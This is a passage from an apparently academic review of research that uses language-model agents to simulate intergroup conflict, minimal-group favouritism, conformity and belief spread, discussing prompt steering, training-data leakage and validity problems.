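Abdurahman and colleagues report that realistic threat had the stronger effect on hostile acts in several sets of simulations with different random seeds, group sizes and housing patterns. The result also held when they varied the agents' moral values, and in a pilot whose prompts stressed the importance of the group. These checks make a chance result unlikely, but every set used the same threat treatment. The researchers chose not to test other wordings in the town because they thought a new wording might change the meaning of the treatment. They also did not rerun the town simulation with another underlying model.

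The pilot also fits the main results less well than the paper suggests. Its estimates were 0.11 for realistic threat and −0.13 for the interaction with symbolic threat, so realistic threat had almost no effect on hostile acts when symbolic threat was present (0.11 − 0.13 = −0.02).

Abdurahman and colleagues compared their agents with human data on hiring. In the same town, employers were more likely to approach attractive candidates for an interview, and the odds of being approached were about 23 per cent lower for candidates with a foreign accent. Studies of people have found both biases. They say that the agents match the direction and approximate size of the human effects, but the two sets of figures are on different scales, so only the direction is easy to compare. Neither effect was statistically significant in the final hiring decisions, of which there were at most 60. The agreement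 on hiring makes it somewhat more credible that the town reproduces familiar social biases. It is little evidence that the agents respond to threat as people do, because a model could have learned the hiring biases without learning how people respond to threat.

Abdurahman and colleagues' strongest argument for using a simulation is that it would be unethical or impossible to frighten the residents of a real town for three days to see whether they attack their neighbours. They also say that no existing human data follow group conflict in comparable detail, and that laboratory studies mostly measure attitudes or imagined behaviour when little is at stake. A simulation lets researchers vary the threats separately and observe every act.

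This explains why a simulation would be useful, but it does not make the results more likely to hold for people. Errors in the simulation are also harder to discover if no human data exist for comparison. The argument applies mainly to violence and long exposure to threat, since the Georgian researchers were able to run a milder version with students. An ethics committee approved their study, which used an invented group, and they told the students the truth afterwards.

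Abdurahman and colleagues agree that simulations should complement human data, not replace them. They propose modelling a particular place, using the simulation to find likely causes of conflict there, and then checking whether the same patterns appear in data from the real place. They had not yet done this when they advised that efforts to reduce conflict should focus on people's sense of material insecurity. That advice may be sound, but they based it on a simulation that used no human data on threat or hostility.

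## Favouritism between arbitrary groups of agents

The residents of the simulated town belonged to minimal groups, but their prompts always specified whether there was a threat. Yujiao Chen studied whether agents favour their own group when threat isn't mentioned, using fifteen OpenAI models, three Claude models and about 4,400 small societies. Most of these agents did, to a degree that depended on whether they lost anything by giving and on what they had seen others do.

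### Minimal groups of people

Henri Tajfel and his colleagues began these experiments around 1970. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes a procedure in which the experimenters divided participants into two groups at random but told them the division was based on something trivial. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) gives the examples of guessing how many dots were on a screen and preferring paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then privately awarded money to pairs of other people, identified only by code number and group. The participants did not interact and could not award money to themselves.

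Many awards were fair, but overall the participants gave more to their own group. They also cared more about beating the other group than about maximizing their own group's earnings. Suppose a participant can award 12 points to a member of their own group and 11 to an outsider, or 9 and 5. Participants leaned towards choices like the second, which gives their own group 3 fewer points but widens its lead from 1 to 4. Billig and Tajfel found favouritism even when they told participants that the groups were random.

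These results are hard to explain with realistic group conflict theory, because the groups had no conflicting interests. Tajfel and Turner proposed instead that people draw part of their self-image from their groups and therefore want those groups to compare well with others. Critics suggested that the participants were only doing what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner replied that very few participants had any idea what the hypothesis was, and that those few did not always act as it predicted. The basic finding has held up well. A study in 20 countries, cited by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, found favouritism in every one, though its strength varied.

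### Chen's small societies

In the main experiments, each society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The program records these awards, along with everyone's group, in a log for each agent. After ten rounds, an agent's history is a log of about thirty entries.

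Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about two candidates, one from each group. Favouritism is the number of points for the candidate from the agent's own group minus the number for the other candidate. It can range from −10 to 10. Chen calculates two effects by comparing conditions that differ in only one respect:

- Label effect = favouritism with group labels but no history − favouritism with neither.
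- History effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels but no history.

For example, an agent might divide the points 5–5 when it sees neither labels nor history, 6–4 when it sees the labels, and 9–1 when it sees both. Its favouritism is then 0, 2 and 8, so the label effect is 2 and the history effect is 6.

### When giving costs something

Chen ran two versions of the experiment. In the costless version, the agent must give away all ten points and is told in the prompt that it receives nothing either way. In the costly version, the agent can keep some or all of the points. The table shows the results for eight of the eighteen models.

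| Underlying model | Costless: label effect | Costless: history effect | Costly: label effect | Costly: history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
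| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the costless version. Their median effect fell from between 6 and 7 points in that version to about 2 in the costly one, while the history effect rose to roughly 3.5 to 8 points on eleven models. A researcher using the costless version would conclude that a label alone is enough to make agents take sides and that experience adds little, whereas the costly version supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

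Chen says that every earlier minimal-group study of language models used a task in which the model gave up nothing by favouring its own group. That choice follows the human experiments, but imperfectly. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) explain in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* that Tajfel's participants knew they would receive whatever the others awarded them. They may therefore have favoured their own group in the hope that its members would do the same for them. Everett and colleagues also report that people in minimal groups favour their own side in games where helping others means giving something up, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

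The label effect drops partly because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide unequally. In one test, agents with the option to keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. If they showed no favouritism without labels, they gave roughly 4.3 points to their own group and 1.7 to the other, so their own group received 72 per cent of the points they gave away. In the version without that option, a label effect of 6 means an 8–2 split, or 80 per cent for their own group. The in-group's share therefore fell much less than the label effect did.

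The same arithmetic affects the history effect. On nearly all the models, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, while those with a history kept at most 2.8. An agent that becomes more generous will show a larger difference in points even if it divides its gifts in the same proportion. Suppose it first gives away 6 points, 72 per cent of them to its own group, and later 9 points in the same proportion. Its measured favouritism rises from 2.6 to 4.0, although its preference for its own group is no stronger. Chen notes the increase in generosity, but the history effect as defined does not separate that increase from any change in partiality.

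### Changes in wording

Small changes to the prompt that had nothing to do with groups also greatly reduced extreme favouritism. In the costless version, between 54 and 58 per cent of the agents' decisions gave all ten points to one candidate. Deleting the sentence that said the agent would receive nothing reduced this to 25 per cent, and adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero.

Chen also tried four wordings of the whole prompt: the original, one in plain prose, a compressed list, and one that said "team" instead of "group". The label effect in the costless version varied by 3 to 5 points across wordings. In the costly version, the label effect was small with every wording, but the history effect was less stable. With plain prose, it fell from 3.77 to −0.10 on GPT-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on GPT-4o. Nine of the stronger models had a history effect above 2 points with every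 wording, and Chen limits the main claim about history to them.

Other checks support that claim. The history effect grew as the number of rounds rose from 0 to 20, though in GPT-5.6 Terra it was close to its maximum after only two rounds. In 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, the effect also extended to strangers who had a group label but did not appear in the agent's past exchanges.

### Scripted histories

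A history contains several things at once, including what the agent did, what it received and how everyone else behaved. To find out what mattered, Chen replaced the real histories with invented ones:

- In the partisan history, each group favours its own members.
- In the even history, everyone divides points equally.
- In the reversed history, the agent's own group favours the other group.
- In the conflicting history, each group generally favours its own members, but the candidate from the agent's group has been stingy to the agent and the candidate from the other group has been generous.

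The agents then made costly decisions with the group labels hidden. They could still recognize the candidates by name from the log.

| Underlying model | Partisan | Even | Reversed | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
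| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After an even history, favouritism was close to zero. After a reversed history, agents on every model gave more to the other group. Neither greater generosity nor a fixed preference for their own group can explain this change of direction. The change also makes it unlikely that the agents were simply reproducing the textbook result that people favour their own group.

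Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed in their group. They use group labels to extend this behaviour to strangers, but the stronger models stop following it when given a particular individual's past behaviour. When past behaviour conflicted with group membership, eleven OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the stingy member of their own group.

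The evidence against a fixed preference is strong, but the remaining effect may not be conformity. In the partisan history, the agent's own group has also treated the agent well, so the agent may be repaying a favour instead of following a norm. In the reversed history, its own group has treated it badly, and both explanations predict the same result. In another script, agents saw only their own past awards, and most models still produced strong favouritism (e.g. 5.36 on GPT-4.1, compared with 5.84 when agents saw only what others had done). An agent that continues its own earlier pattern is being consistent rather than conforming to a group.

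#### Models that divided the points evenly

GPT-6 Astra divided the points 5–5 in 590 of 592 replies in the societies that formed without a script. This doesn't show that the model is impartial, because it showed strong favouritism after a partisan script. Chen attributes the equal splits to the even history that Astra's agents created by dividing equally at the start. When the agents saw only their own scripted favouritism, they hardly copied it (0.23), but they did copy that of others (4.96). Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly.

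Claude Opus 5.5 fits the conformity account less well. Its agents copied examples of generosity towards the other group but largely ignored examples of favouritism towards their own. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour one's own side. That is a disposition, but the opposite of the one psychologists usually mean.

Conformity also does not explain how favouritism begins. In the first round, agents have not yet seen anyone act, so a partisan society must start from their response to the labels. In the scripted experiments, Chen supplied the initial favouritism.

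### Whether people also conform

Tajfel's first explanation was close to Chen's. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016) recounts that he attributed favouritism to the social expectations people bring into the laboratory. He later turned to self-esteem as an explanation.

Some of the human experiments they review resemble the scripted histories. Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn told participants that members of the other group had favoured them in earlier trials, and favouritism stopped. It could become stronger when participants believed their own group had favoured them. Rabbie and colleagues told some participants they would receive only the money awarded by the other group, and those participants then favoured that group. This suggests that people cared about who could reward them, which differs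 from copying what they had seen.

Yamagishi and Mifune tested the role of reputation by having participants divide money with another person whose group they knew. Favouritism disappeared when the other person did not know the participant's group. Someone who wants their group's acceptance has little reason to favour a member who will never know that they belong to it. In a continuing society, Chen's agents might have a similar reputational reason to favour their own group, but the language model gains nothing from a good reputation after the call ends.

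Durrheim and colleagues also studied how favouritism develops over time by having 1,005 South African students play 40-round games with up to 14 players. In each round, everyone gave one token to any player, including themselves, and then saw what the others had done. The tokens had no cash value, because all the students received the same payment. In minimal groups, the share of gifts that went to the player's own group rose slightly over the rounds. This did not happen among players without group labels. The researchers suggest that emerging norms and the changing balances between players may explain the rise.

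Conformity is therefore a reasonable partial account of people, and psychologists had proposed versions of it long before anyone tested agents. But copying what one has just seen cannot be the whole account, because Tajfel's participants favoured their own group without seeing anyone else's awards. They could have been following norms learned outside the laboratory. Other human results are hard to explain by reciprocity alone. In an experiment by Gaertner and Insko, men favoured their own group only when their rewards depended on others, while women did so either way. Chen's results can suggest which human experiment to run next, such as one with scripted histories, but the study had no human participants.

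### When agents change groups

The common in-group identity model is about two groups becoming one. Chen let agents switch groups but did not merge any. In these runs, three groups of four agents began with very different amounts of wealth, which all the agents could see. After ten rounds, each agent could join another group for free and keep its wealth.

Hardly any agents accepted. Out of 2,304 offers, agents on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models accepted none, and those on six others accepted at most 10 per cent. Poor agents mostly explained their refusals by saying that members of their group had supported them. A direct invitation from a richer group had more effect on some models. It persuaded all the agents on GPT-4o-mini and 93 per cent on GPT-4o, but no more than 3 per cent on six others, including GPT-5.4 and o3.

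Chen then gave the agents scripted futures in which they had moved to a new group. When asked to divide points between a stranger from their old group and one from their new group, agents on 14 of the 15 models favoured the new group. On GPT-5.6 Terra, the difference was 9.8 points out of 10. This looks like the change the common in-group identity model predicts, but when agents on Terra, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini were questioned, 79 to 89 per cent still said they preferred their old group.

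Agents that change their behaviour while still reporting their old loyalty do not support an explanation based on belonging. Their reports may not measure anything like a sense of belonging, in which case the experiment has no measure of the intervening variable. Even if the reports had matched the awards, one agent changing groups would differ from two groups merging. Everett and colleagues review several human experiments that come closer to a merger, in which people cooperated more after researchers drew attention to a larger group that included both sides.

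Agents on GPT-5.6 Luna and o3 kept rewarding members of their former group who had treated them well, but gave little to strangers from that group. Agents on Terra and the GPT-4 models shifted all their generosity to the new group.

### Persecution by the other group

In another experiment, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds of a scripted future. If an outside threat unites people, as the mediation study suggested for disputes, favouritism should have risen. There was no general effect across the models. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 on GPT-5.1, so a researcher who tested only one of them could have reported either support for the theory or the opposite effect, depending on the model.

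Again, agents' reports were a poor guide to their behaviour. On GPT-6 Astra, identification with the persecuted group rose by 4.5 points on a scale from −6 to 6, but the agents treated unfamiliar members of that group exactly as before. When a neutral third group was available, no agents on GPT-4.1 or Astra said they would leave, yet all of them gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when offered the chance. Most agents that left on any model joined the neutral group rather than their persecutors, a sensible choice given that the persecutors were robbing them.

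Persecution by an agent's own group had a more consistent effect. Identification turned negative on every model, and on most of them the agents kept nearly all their points. Chen then compared three remedies: an apology from the offenders, repayment of the points by the offenders, and a public reprimand from the rest of the group. On Terra, favouritism 15 rounds after the persecution was 2.3 with no remedy, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. The conformity account predicts that a reprimand will work best, because it shows the agent what the group approves of. A reprimand could also work because it makes further mistreatment less likely.

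### Human patterns that did not appear

Chen also looked for several patterns known from research on people, and three failed to appear:

- People often judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same, which psychologists call the black-sheep effect. The agents showed no such effect. On the smaller GPT models and o3, they gave the cheat from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than an equally guilty outsider.
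- Social identity theory predicts that members of a disadvantaged group will try to move up when the boundaries are open. At most 8 per cent of poor agents accepted the free move.
- Chen expected that a winner who shared a prize would make agents more generous to the rest of that winner's group. The agents treated the winner differently but not the others.

The last result contradicted a prediction of Chen's own account. Chen's explanation is that one generous act is enough to change an individual's reputation but not to establish a norm, which takes repeated behaviour. That is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

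One pattern resembled human behaviour. Rich agents favoured their own group less than poor agents did (1.2 versus 5.5 points on GPT-4.1). In the South African games, players who started with more tokens gave more to the poorer group than to their own, while poorer players favoured their own group. The difference between rich and poor agents disappeared when Chen stopped including everyone's wealth in the prompt.

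### Scarcity and human outsiders

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran societies of 20 agents for 500 turns on six fairly small models. Agents could compliment, criticize or cooperate with one another, and each action changed a trust score between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount. When group labels were visible, average trust in an agent's own group was 0.014 to 0.100 higher than in the other group, depending on the model, but there was practically no difference when the labels were hidden.

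Lee then limited each agent to two of the most valuable friendly actions in every ten turns. Under realistic group conflict theory, we might expect this limit to increase favouritism. Favouritism did not increase significantly on any model, and the average fell on all six. This is weak evidence against the theory, because each agent had its own allowance and the groups did not compete for it. The limit also left the agents with fewer ways to create large differences in trust.

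In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents a points task modelled on Tajfel's. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but not when the prompt described the other group as human. This is a problem for simulating human participants, because people in minimal groups do favour their own side against other humans. Telling the agents that everyone involved is a person would seem more faithful to the human experiments, but it might remove the effect researchers want to study.

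Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Truth or Tribe* that agents accepted more wrong answers from other agents with similar personas. But similarity could give an agent a reason to trust another, so these were not minimal groups.

### The choice of model as a threat to validity

In the costless task, the label effect ranged from zero on GPT-6 Astra to 9.57 on GPT-5.6 Terra. The zero effect seems to contradict the human finding, and the effect of 9.57 exaggerates it, since people also make many fair awards. Newer models did not converge on human behaviour. The effect rose from 4.86 on GPT-4.1 to 9.24 on GPT-5.4, then fell to zero on Astra.

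Psychologists can reduce the influence of unusual individuals by recruiting more people from the population they want to describe. Adding more models does not have the same effect, because models are not members of a human population. Chen treats the fifteen OpenAI models as independent units in some statistical tests, but they come from one company and probably share training data and methods. The tests can indicate whether a pattern is common among these models, but not how common it is among people.

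Some models also refuse to take part. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave a minimal-group task to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. When the groups were named after Klee and Kandinsky and the prompt did not mention psychology, the model refused 14.4 per cent of the time. Naming the experiment raised this to 23.8 per cent. But for invented groups chosen by a coin flip, naming the experiment reduced refusals from 19.4 to 10.0 per cent. Adding a one-sentence personality to the prompt, whether agreeable or disagreeable, brought refusals below 5 per cent in every condition.

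Refusals matter because researchers can measure favouritism only in the replies that remain. When the Klee and Kandinsky groups and the experiment were named, Bose found favouritism of about 0.22 on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 gives everything to the agent's own group. The human figure used for comparison was 0.35. If the 23.8 per cent of replies that were refusals had all been even splits, the agents' average would have been about 0.17. If they had all given everything to the agent's own group, it would have been about 0.41. The model could therefore fall well below the human figure or above it, depending on the missing replies.

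## Results produced by the prompt or by training texts

When Chen deleted one sentence from a prompt, the share of decisions in which agents gave everything to one candidate fell by more than half. A model's refusal rate changed when Bose named the experiment in the prompt. Neither edit changed the situation the agents were supposed to face. A simulated result can therefore come from an instruction in the prompt or from a description of the experiment in the model's training texts.

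### An audit of 576 simulations

The broadest evidence comes from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a preregistered audit of research in which language-model agents interact. The auditors searched four databases for work from December 2022 to May 2026 and found 350 papers that met their conditions. These papers contained 576 separate studies. The auditors judged each one by six criteria, whose initials form the name:

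- Profile means that the agents have characteristics of their own, such as an age, a personality or a role.
- Interaction means that what one agent writes or does affects another. A prompt that merely states that ten others chose option A does not count.
- Memory means that agents carry something over from one round to the next.
- Minimal control means that the prompt contains no instruction to show the behaviour under study.
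- Unawareness means that models cannot work out from the prompt which phenomenon the researcher is studying.
- Realism means that the researchers compare the outcome with data on people, and not only with a mathematical model.

| Criterion | All studies that met it | Negotiation studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Interaction | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | 83.5% | 96.0% |
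| Minimal control | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| Unawareness | 37.7% | 52.2% |
| Realism | 36.1% | 15.4% |

The auditors found that 91.1 per cent of studies failed at least one criterion and that only 14 studies met all six. Each percentage excludes studies whose papers lacked the necessary information. The auditors regard the percentages in the table as upper limits, because researchers who do not publish their prompts may well have steered their agents.

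The 26 negotiation studies, which include simulations of civil mediation, did better than average on prompts, but only 4 compared their outcomes with human data. Their near-perfect score for profiles means little, because a study passes if its agents have roles, and every negotiation has roles such as buyer and seller.

The 91.1 per cent figure partly reflects the number of criteria. For example, a simulation of a one-off vote fails the memory criterion even though the voters have nothing to remember. The auditors apply the criteria only to claims about people and exempt research on how groups of AI agents behave in their own right, so a study can fail the audit as social psychology and still be sound research on agents.

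### How the auditors judged prompts

A steering instruction tells the agent to show the behaviour that the study then reports. The auditors count an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported result would probably disappear. In a study of rumours, for example, agents need an instruction to talk to their neighbours but not one to be sceptical. Whether an instruction is acceptable also depends on the research question. Giving most agents selfish personalities would spoil a study of how people in general share money, but not a study of how selfish people share it. Similarly, the conflict styles in AgentMediation's prompts are acceptable in a study of how well competitive people do in disputes, but not in a study of how competitive people in disputes tend to be.

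The most accurate test would be to remove each suspect sentence and run the simulation again. That was not feasible for 576 studies, so the auditors gave six recent models the prompts and the result each study was looking for. On average, the models flagged 50.6 per cent of the prompts as steering the agents, but they differed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27 per cent. Human auditors also assessed 33 of the simulations, and the models' agreement with them was modest (mean kappa 0.49, range 0.24 to 0.61). The models tended to flag assigned personality traits, which the human auditors accepted as a way of making agents differ, so the true share of steering prompts could be well below half.

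To test for unawareness, the auditors gave the same six models each study's prompt, then told them to forget those instructions and name the social phenomenon under study. The models identified the purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases overall, 54 per cent for negotiation and 84 per cent for conformity. In a pilot review, older models such as GPT-4o identified it in 50.8 per cent of cases, and the auditors conclude that more capable models recognise more experiments. That is plausible, but the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers, which could explain some of the increase.

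The question also contained a clue, because it mentioned a replication of a social experiment. The 65.2 per cent figure is an estimate of how often models can identify the experiment when asked. Agents may identify it less often while playing their roles, and the figure does not show that identification changed any agent's behaviour. Researchers have to rerun the experiments to find out whether it did.

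### Belief in fake news

The auditors reran five published simulations, first as designed and then with the suspect features changed. They chose simulations they already considered faulty, so we cannot infer from these five cases how often such faults matter across the field.

One of them, by Liu and colleagues, concerned the spread of fake news. Thirty agents with different ages and personalities talked for 20 rounds, and two of them believed a false story at the start. In each round, every agent chose three others to talk to, reflected on what it had heard and decided whether to believe the story. The original prompt instructed each agent to show confirmation bias, as humans often do, by being "more inclined to believe information aligning with your pre-existing beliefs".

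The auditors ran six news stories three times each on GPT-3.5, an old model. On average, 56.1 per cent of agents believed the story at the end with the bias instruction, compared with 32.8 per cent without it, a difference of 23.3 points (95 per cent interval 11.5 to 35.1). When the auditors reworded the rest of the prompt, a difference of 16.1 points remained, so the result does not depend on one phrasing.

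The instruction clearly raised belief in the story, but apparently not through confirmation bias. Of the 30 agents, 28 began without believing the story, so favouring their existing beliefs should have made them resist it. The auditors also told agents to favour information that contradicts their existing beliefs. That should have made them more credulous, but the outcome was closer to the runs with no instruction than to the original ones. In the original version, agents repeated the instruction in their reasoning and then endorsed the story. The remark about human bias may have led the model to portray a gullible person.

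Without the instruction, a third of the agents still believed the news, so the effect was smaller but did not disappear. The lower figure is not necessarily closer to human behaviour. Without the instruction, agents often used the model's general knowledge to reject false stories. They used basic geography to reject a story about hurricanes at the equator, and in nearly all runs every agent disbelieved it within five rounds. Many people would not know enough about hurricanes to do that. The auditors measured the effect of one sentence, but they did not compare either percentage with the beliefs of real people.

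### Friends and enemies

The auditors also reran Cisneros-Velarde's simulation of balance theory. According to this theory, which Heider proposed in 1946, people adjust their friendships and enmities until they are balanced. A group of three is balanced if all three are friends or if two friends share an enemy. In a later version by Davis, three mutual enemies are also balanced.

In the original simulation, a prompt might state that the agent liked Individual J, that J disliked Individual K, and that the agent liked K. The agent then had to state whether its new opinion of J would be positive or negative. All the frontier models in the audit identified the purpose of this prompt.

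In the auditors' version, each agent had a name and a personality, and had to infer from conversation how the other two felt about each other. The agents described their opinions in their own words, and a program classified each opinion as positive or negative by its emotional tone. Three agents have six opinions of one another, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible starting positions. The auditors ran each position ten times on Llama 3 70B. The share of groups that ended in balance fell from 60.7 per cent in the original version to 34.4 per cent in theirs.

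The researchers conclude that the original agents had acted out a theory they recognised. The agents' written reasoning supports this, since it often mentioned Heider's theory by name. But the new version also left out information that people would need in order to balance their relationships. Someone who does not know that two friends hate each other has no reason to choose between them. Missing information is probably not the whole explanation, because agents who had befriended two enemies typically remarked on the conflict and kept both friends anyway. A fairer comparison would state the relationships plainly within an ordinary story, rather than in a list that reveals the theory.

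The new measurement could also have lowered the figure, but it probably didn't. If the tone program misread one opinion in ten, it would record all six opinions in a balanced group correctly only 0.9⁶ = 53 per cent of the time, which could by itself reduce 61 per cent to about 32. But the auditors describe this measurement as part of the change to how agents interact, and changing the interaction alone made almost no difference.

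### A pattern that survived

One of the five results held up. De Marzo and colleagues had simulated a growing social network in which each newcomer chooses friends among the existing members. As in many real networks, a few members ended up with very many friends and most had few. In such a network, the share of members with *k* friends falls roughly in proportion to *k*^−α. The usual explanation is that newcomers prefer people who are already popular, and the original prompt listed how many friends each member had.

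The auditors hid these numbers. Each newcomer talked with every member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and then chose up to three friends. The same lopsided pattern appeared with 300 agents and five runs. The exponent α was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one. This difference is consistent with chance (95 per cent interval −0.37 to 0.84), but the interval is wide enough that the two networks could still differ noticeably.

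The pattern thus did not require the popularity figures in the prompt. But newcomers who cannot see who is popular cannot choose friends on that basis, so the pattern probably had a different cause in each version. Without the figures, for example, every newcomer may have been drawn to the members who seemed friendliest. Even if a result persists when the prompt changes, the theory's explanation may remain untested.

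In the other two reruns, the original results weakened. Messages passed along a chain of agents lost their meaning faster when the prompt no longer asked for accuracy, and agents followed a majority less often when they had to learn its opinion through conversation.

### Changes that should not matter

Wording can affect a simulation even when it contains no instruction about behaviour. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured this by having agents imitate a model whose correct behaviour is known exactly. In the simplest version, each person's opinion is a number between −1 and 1, and at each step it becomes the average of the neighbours' opinions:

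xᵢ(t + 1) = (1/nᵢ) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over the nᵢ neighbours j of person i.

The researchers had a language model turn each number into a written opinion, update the opinion after reading the neighbours' posts, and turn it back into a number. They could then calculate how much the simulation's results differed from the formula's. Some prompts kept the difference small, but minor rewording and even extra blank space changed it. The models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes.

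In research on conflict, no formula gives the correct amount of anger after a broken promise. If two equivalent prompts produce different amounts, a researcher cannot tell which is right without human data. Testing many wordings at least shows how much of a result depends on phrasing, as it did in Chen's experiments.

### The leakage argument

Anyone with access to a prompt can check it for steering instructions, but few researchers can inspect all of a commercial model's training data, so training leakage is harder to detect. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raised this problem in response to a simulation of the "naming game" by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli. In this game, two randomly paired agents each choose a name from a list, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they do not. After many rounds with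 changing partners, the whole population comes to use the same name, although no one has told the agents to agree.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. The texts used to train language models include the research literature, with its descriptions of famous experiments and their results.
2. Given a prompt that describes such an experiment, a model can identify the type of situation and how it usually turns out.
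3. The model may draw on this knowledge when it writes an agent's replies.
4. The replies may then be the same as they would be if the agents had responded to the situation in the way that people do.
5. Agreement with the literature therefore cannot tell us which of the two happened.

The argument holds even if the model has only a general idea of what participants do in such experiments and has not memorised a passage word for word. It is an objection to an inference, much like the earlier point that an outcome cannot decide between two theories that both predict it. It does not establish that leakage occurred.

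Barrie and Törnberg tested the second premise by showing 14 models the game's rules and asking what the game resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that everyone would converge, though the models were less reliable on this question. The test did not address the third premise, because a model's knowledge of the game may not affect how it plays.

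The argument applies readily to theories of conflict. A model trained on psychology textbooks could write the raids and reconciliation of the Robbers Cave experiment for two groups of agents, much as a novelist who had read about the experiment could write the story without feeling any rivalry.

### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that leakage is a serious problem for some simulations but deny that it explains their own results. They chose a game in which all the names are equally good, so recognising the game does not let an agent predict which name will win.

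The researchers also asked models how many players were involved, and every answer was two. The models recommended sticking to the first name that works, but this strategy would prevent a large population from agreeing, because different pairs would succeed with different names and then keep using them. The populations did agree, so the agents must have adjusted to the partners they met.

Other results are even harder to explain as recall. A small minority of agents committed to a new name could overturn an established one. Agents reciting the advice to keep a successful convention should have resisted the change. Some Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned their shared name without any such minority. Populations also favoured certain names although individual agents had shown no preference when tested alone, and the strength and direction of this bias differed between models.

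This is a good defence of the naming-game study. The agents could not have learned from the literature which name to prefer, and a textbook account would not include spontaneous changes of convention. But it works because the literature leaves so much of the outcome open. Flint Ashery and colleagues contrast their game with the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People are known to reject unfair offers. In informal tests in early 2024, most models reported basing their choices in this game on published research.

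Theories of conflict are more like the ultimatum game than the naming game. Textbooks report that competition makes groups hostile and that joint tasks reconcile them, so a model that recognises the situation can also predict the direction of the result. In the naming game, the strongest evidence against leakage is that each model has its own biases, but these biases are also evidence that the agents differ from people. They support a claim about agents, which is the kind of claim Flint Ashery and colleagues mainly wanted to make.

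### Disguised experiments

One way to test for leakage is to keep an experiment's structure but replace whatever makes it recognisable. A result that depends on recall should then weaken. Bose did this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants say which of three lines matches another line. Before they answer, several people secretly working for the experimenter all give the same wrong answer. Real participants follow the group on roughly a third of such trials.

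Each agent read five scripted wrong answers before giving its own. Half the prompts named the Asch experiment, and half described a routine group task. Separately, half asked the agent to match the lines from Asch's study, and half asked it to match strings of invented symbols. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the group, with 120 answers in each condition.

| Underlying model | Lines, not named | Lines, named | Symbols, not named | Symbols, named |
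|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

Almost no agent conformed without the name, but when it was included, gpt-oss-120B followed the group more than twice as often as people do. In some of these replies, it stated the correct length but then chose the group's answer. A researcher who ran only the named version with lines would have reported strong conformity in a model that otherwise showed none.

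The models also differed in how they responded to invented symbols. When Bose's prompt named the experiment and described the agent as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 per cent of cases with lines but only 3.8 per cent with symbols, as we would expect if the effect depended on the textbook version of the experiment. Under the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7 per cent of cases with lines and still did so in 85.8 per cent with symbols. It seems to have applied a general idea of what happens in conformity experiments to material it had not seen before. Bose found this by removing the experiment's name from the prompt, since disguising the content alone would not have shown it.

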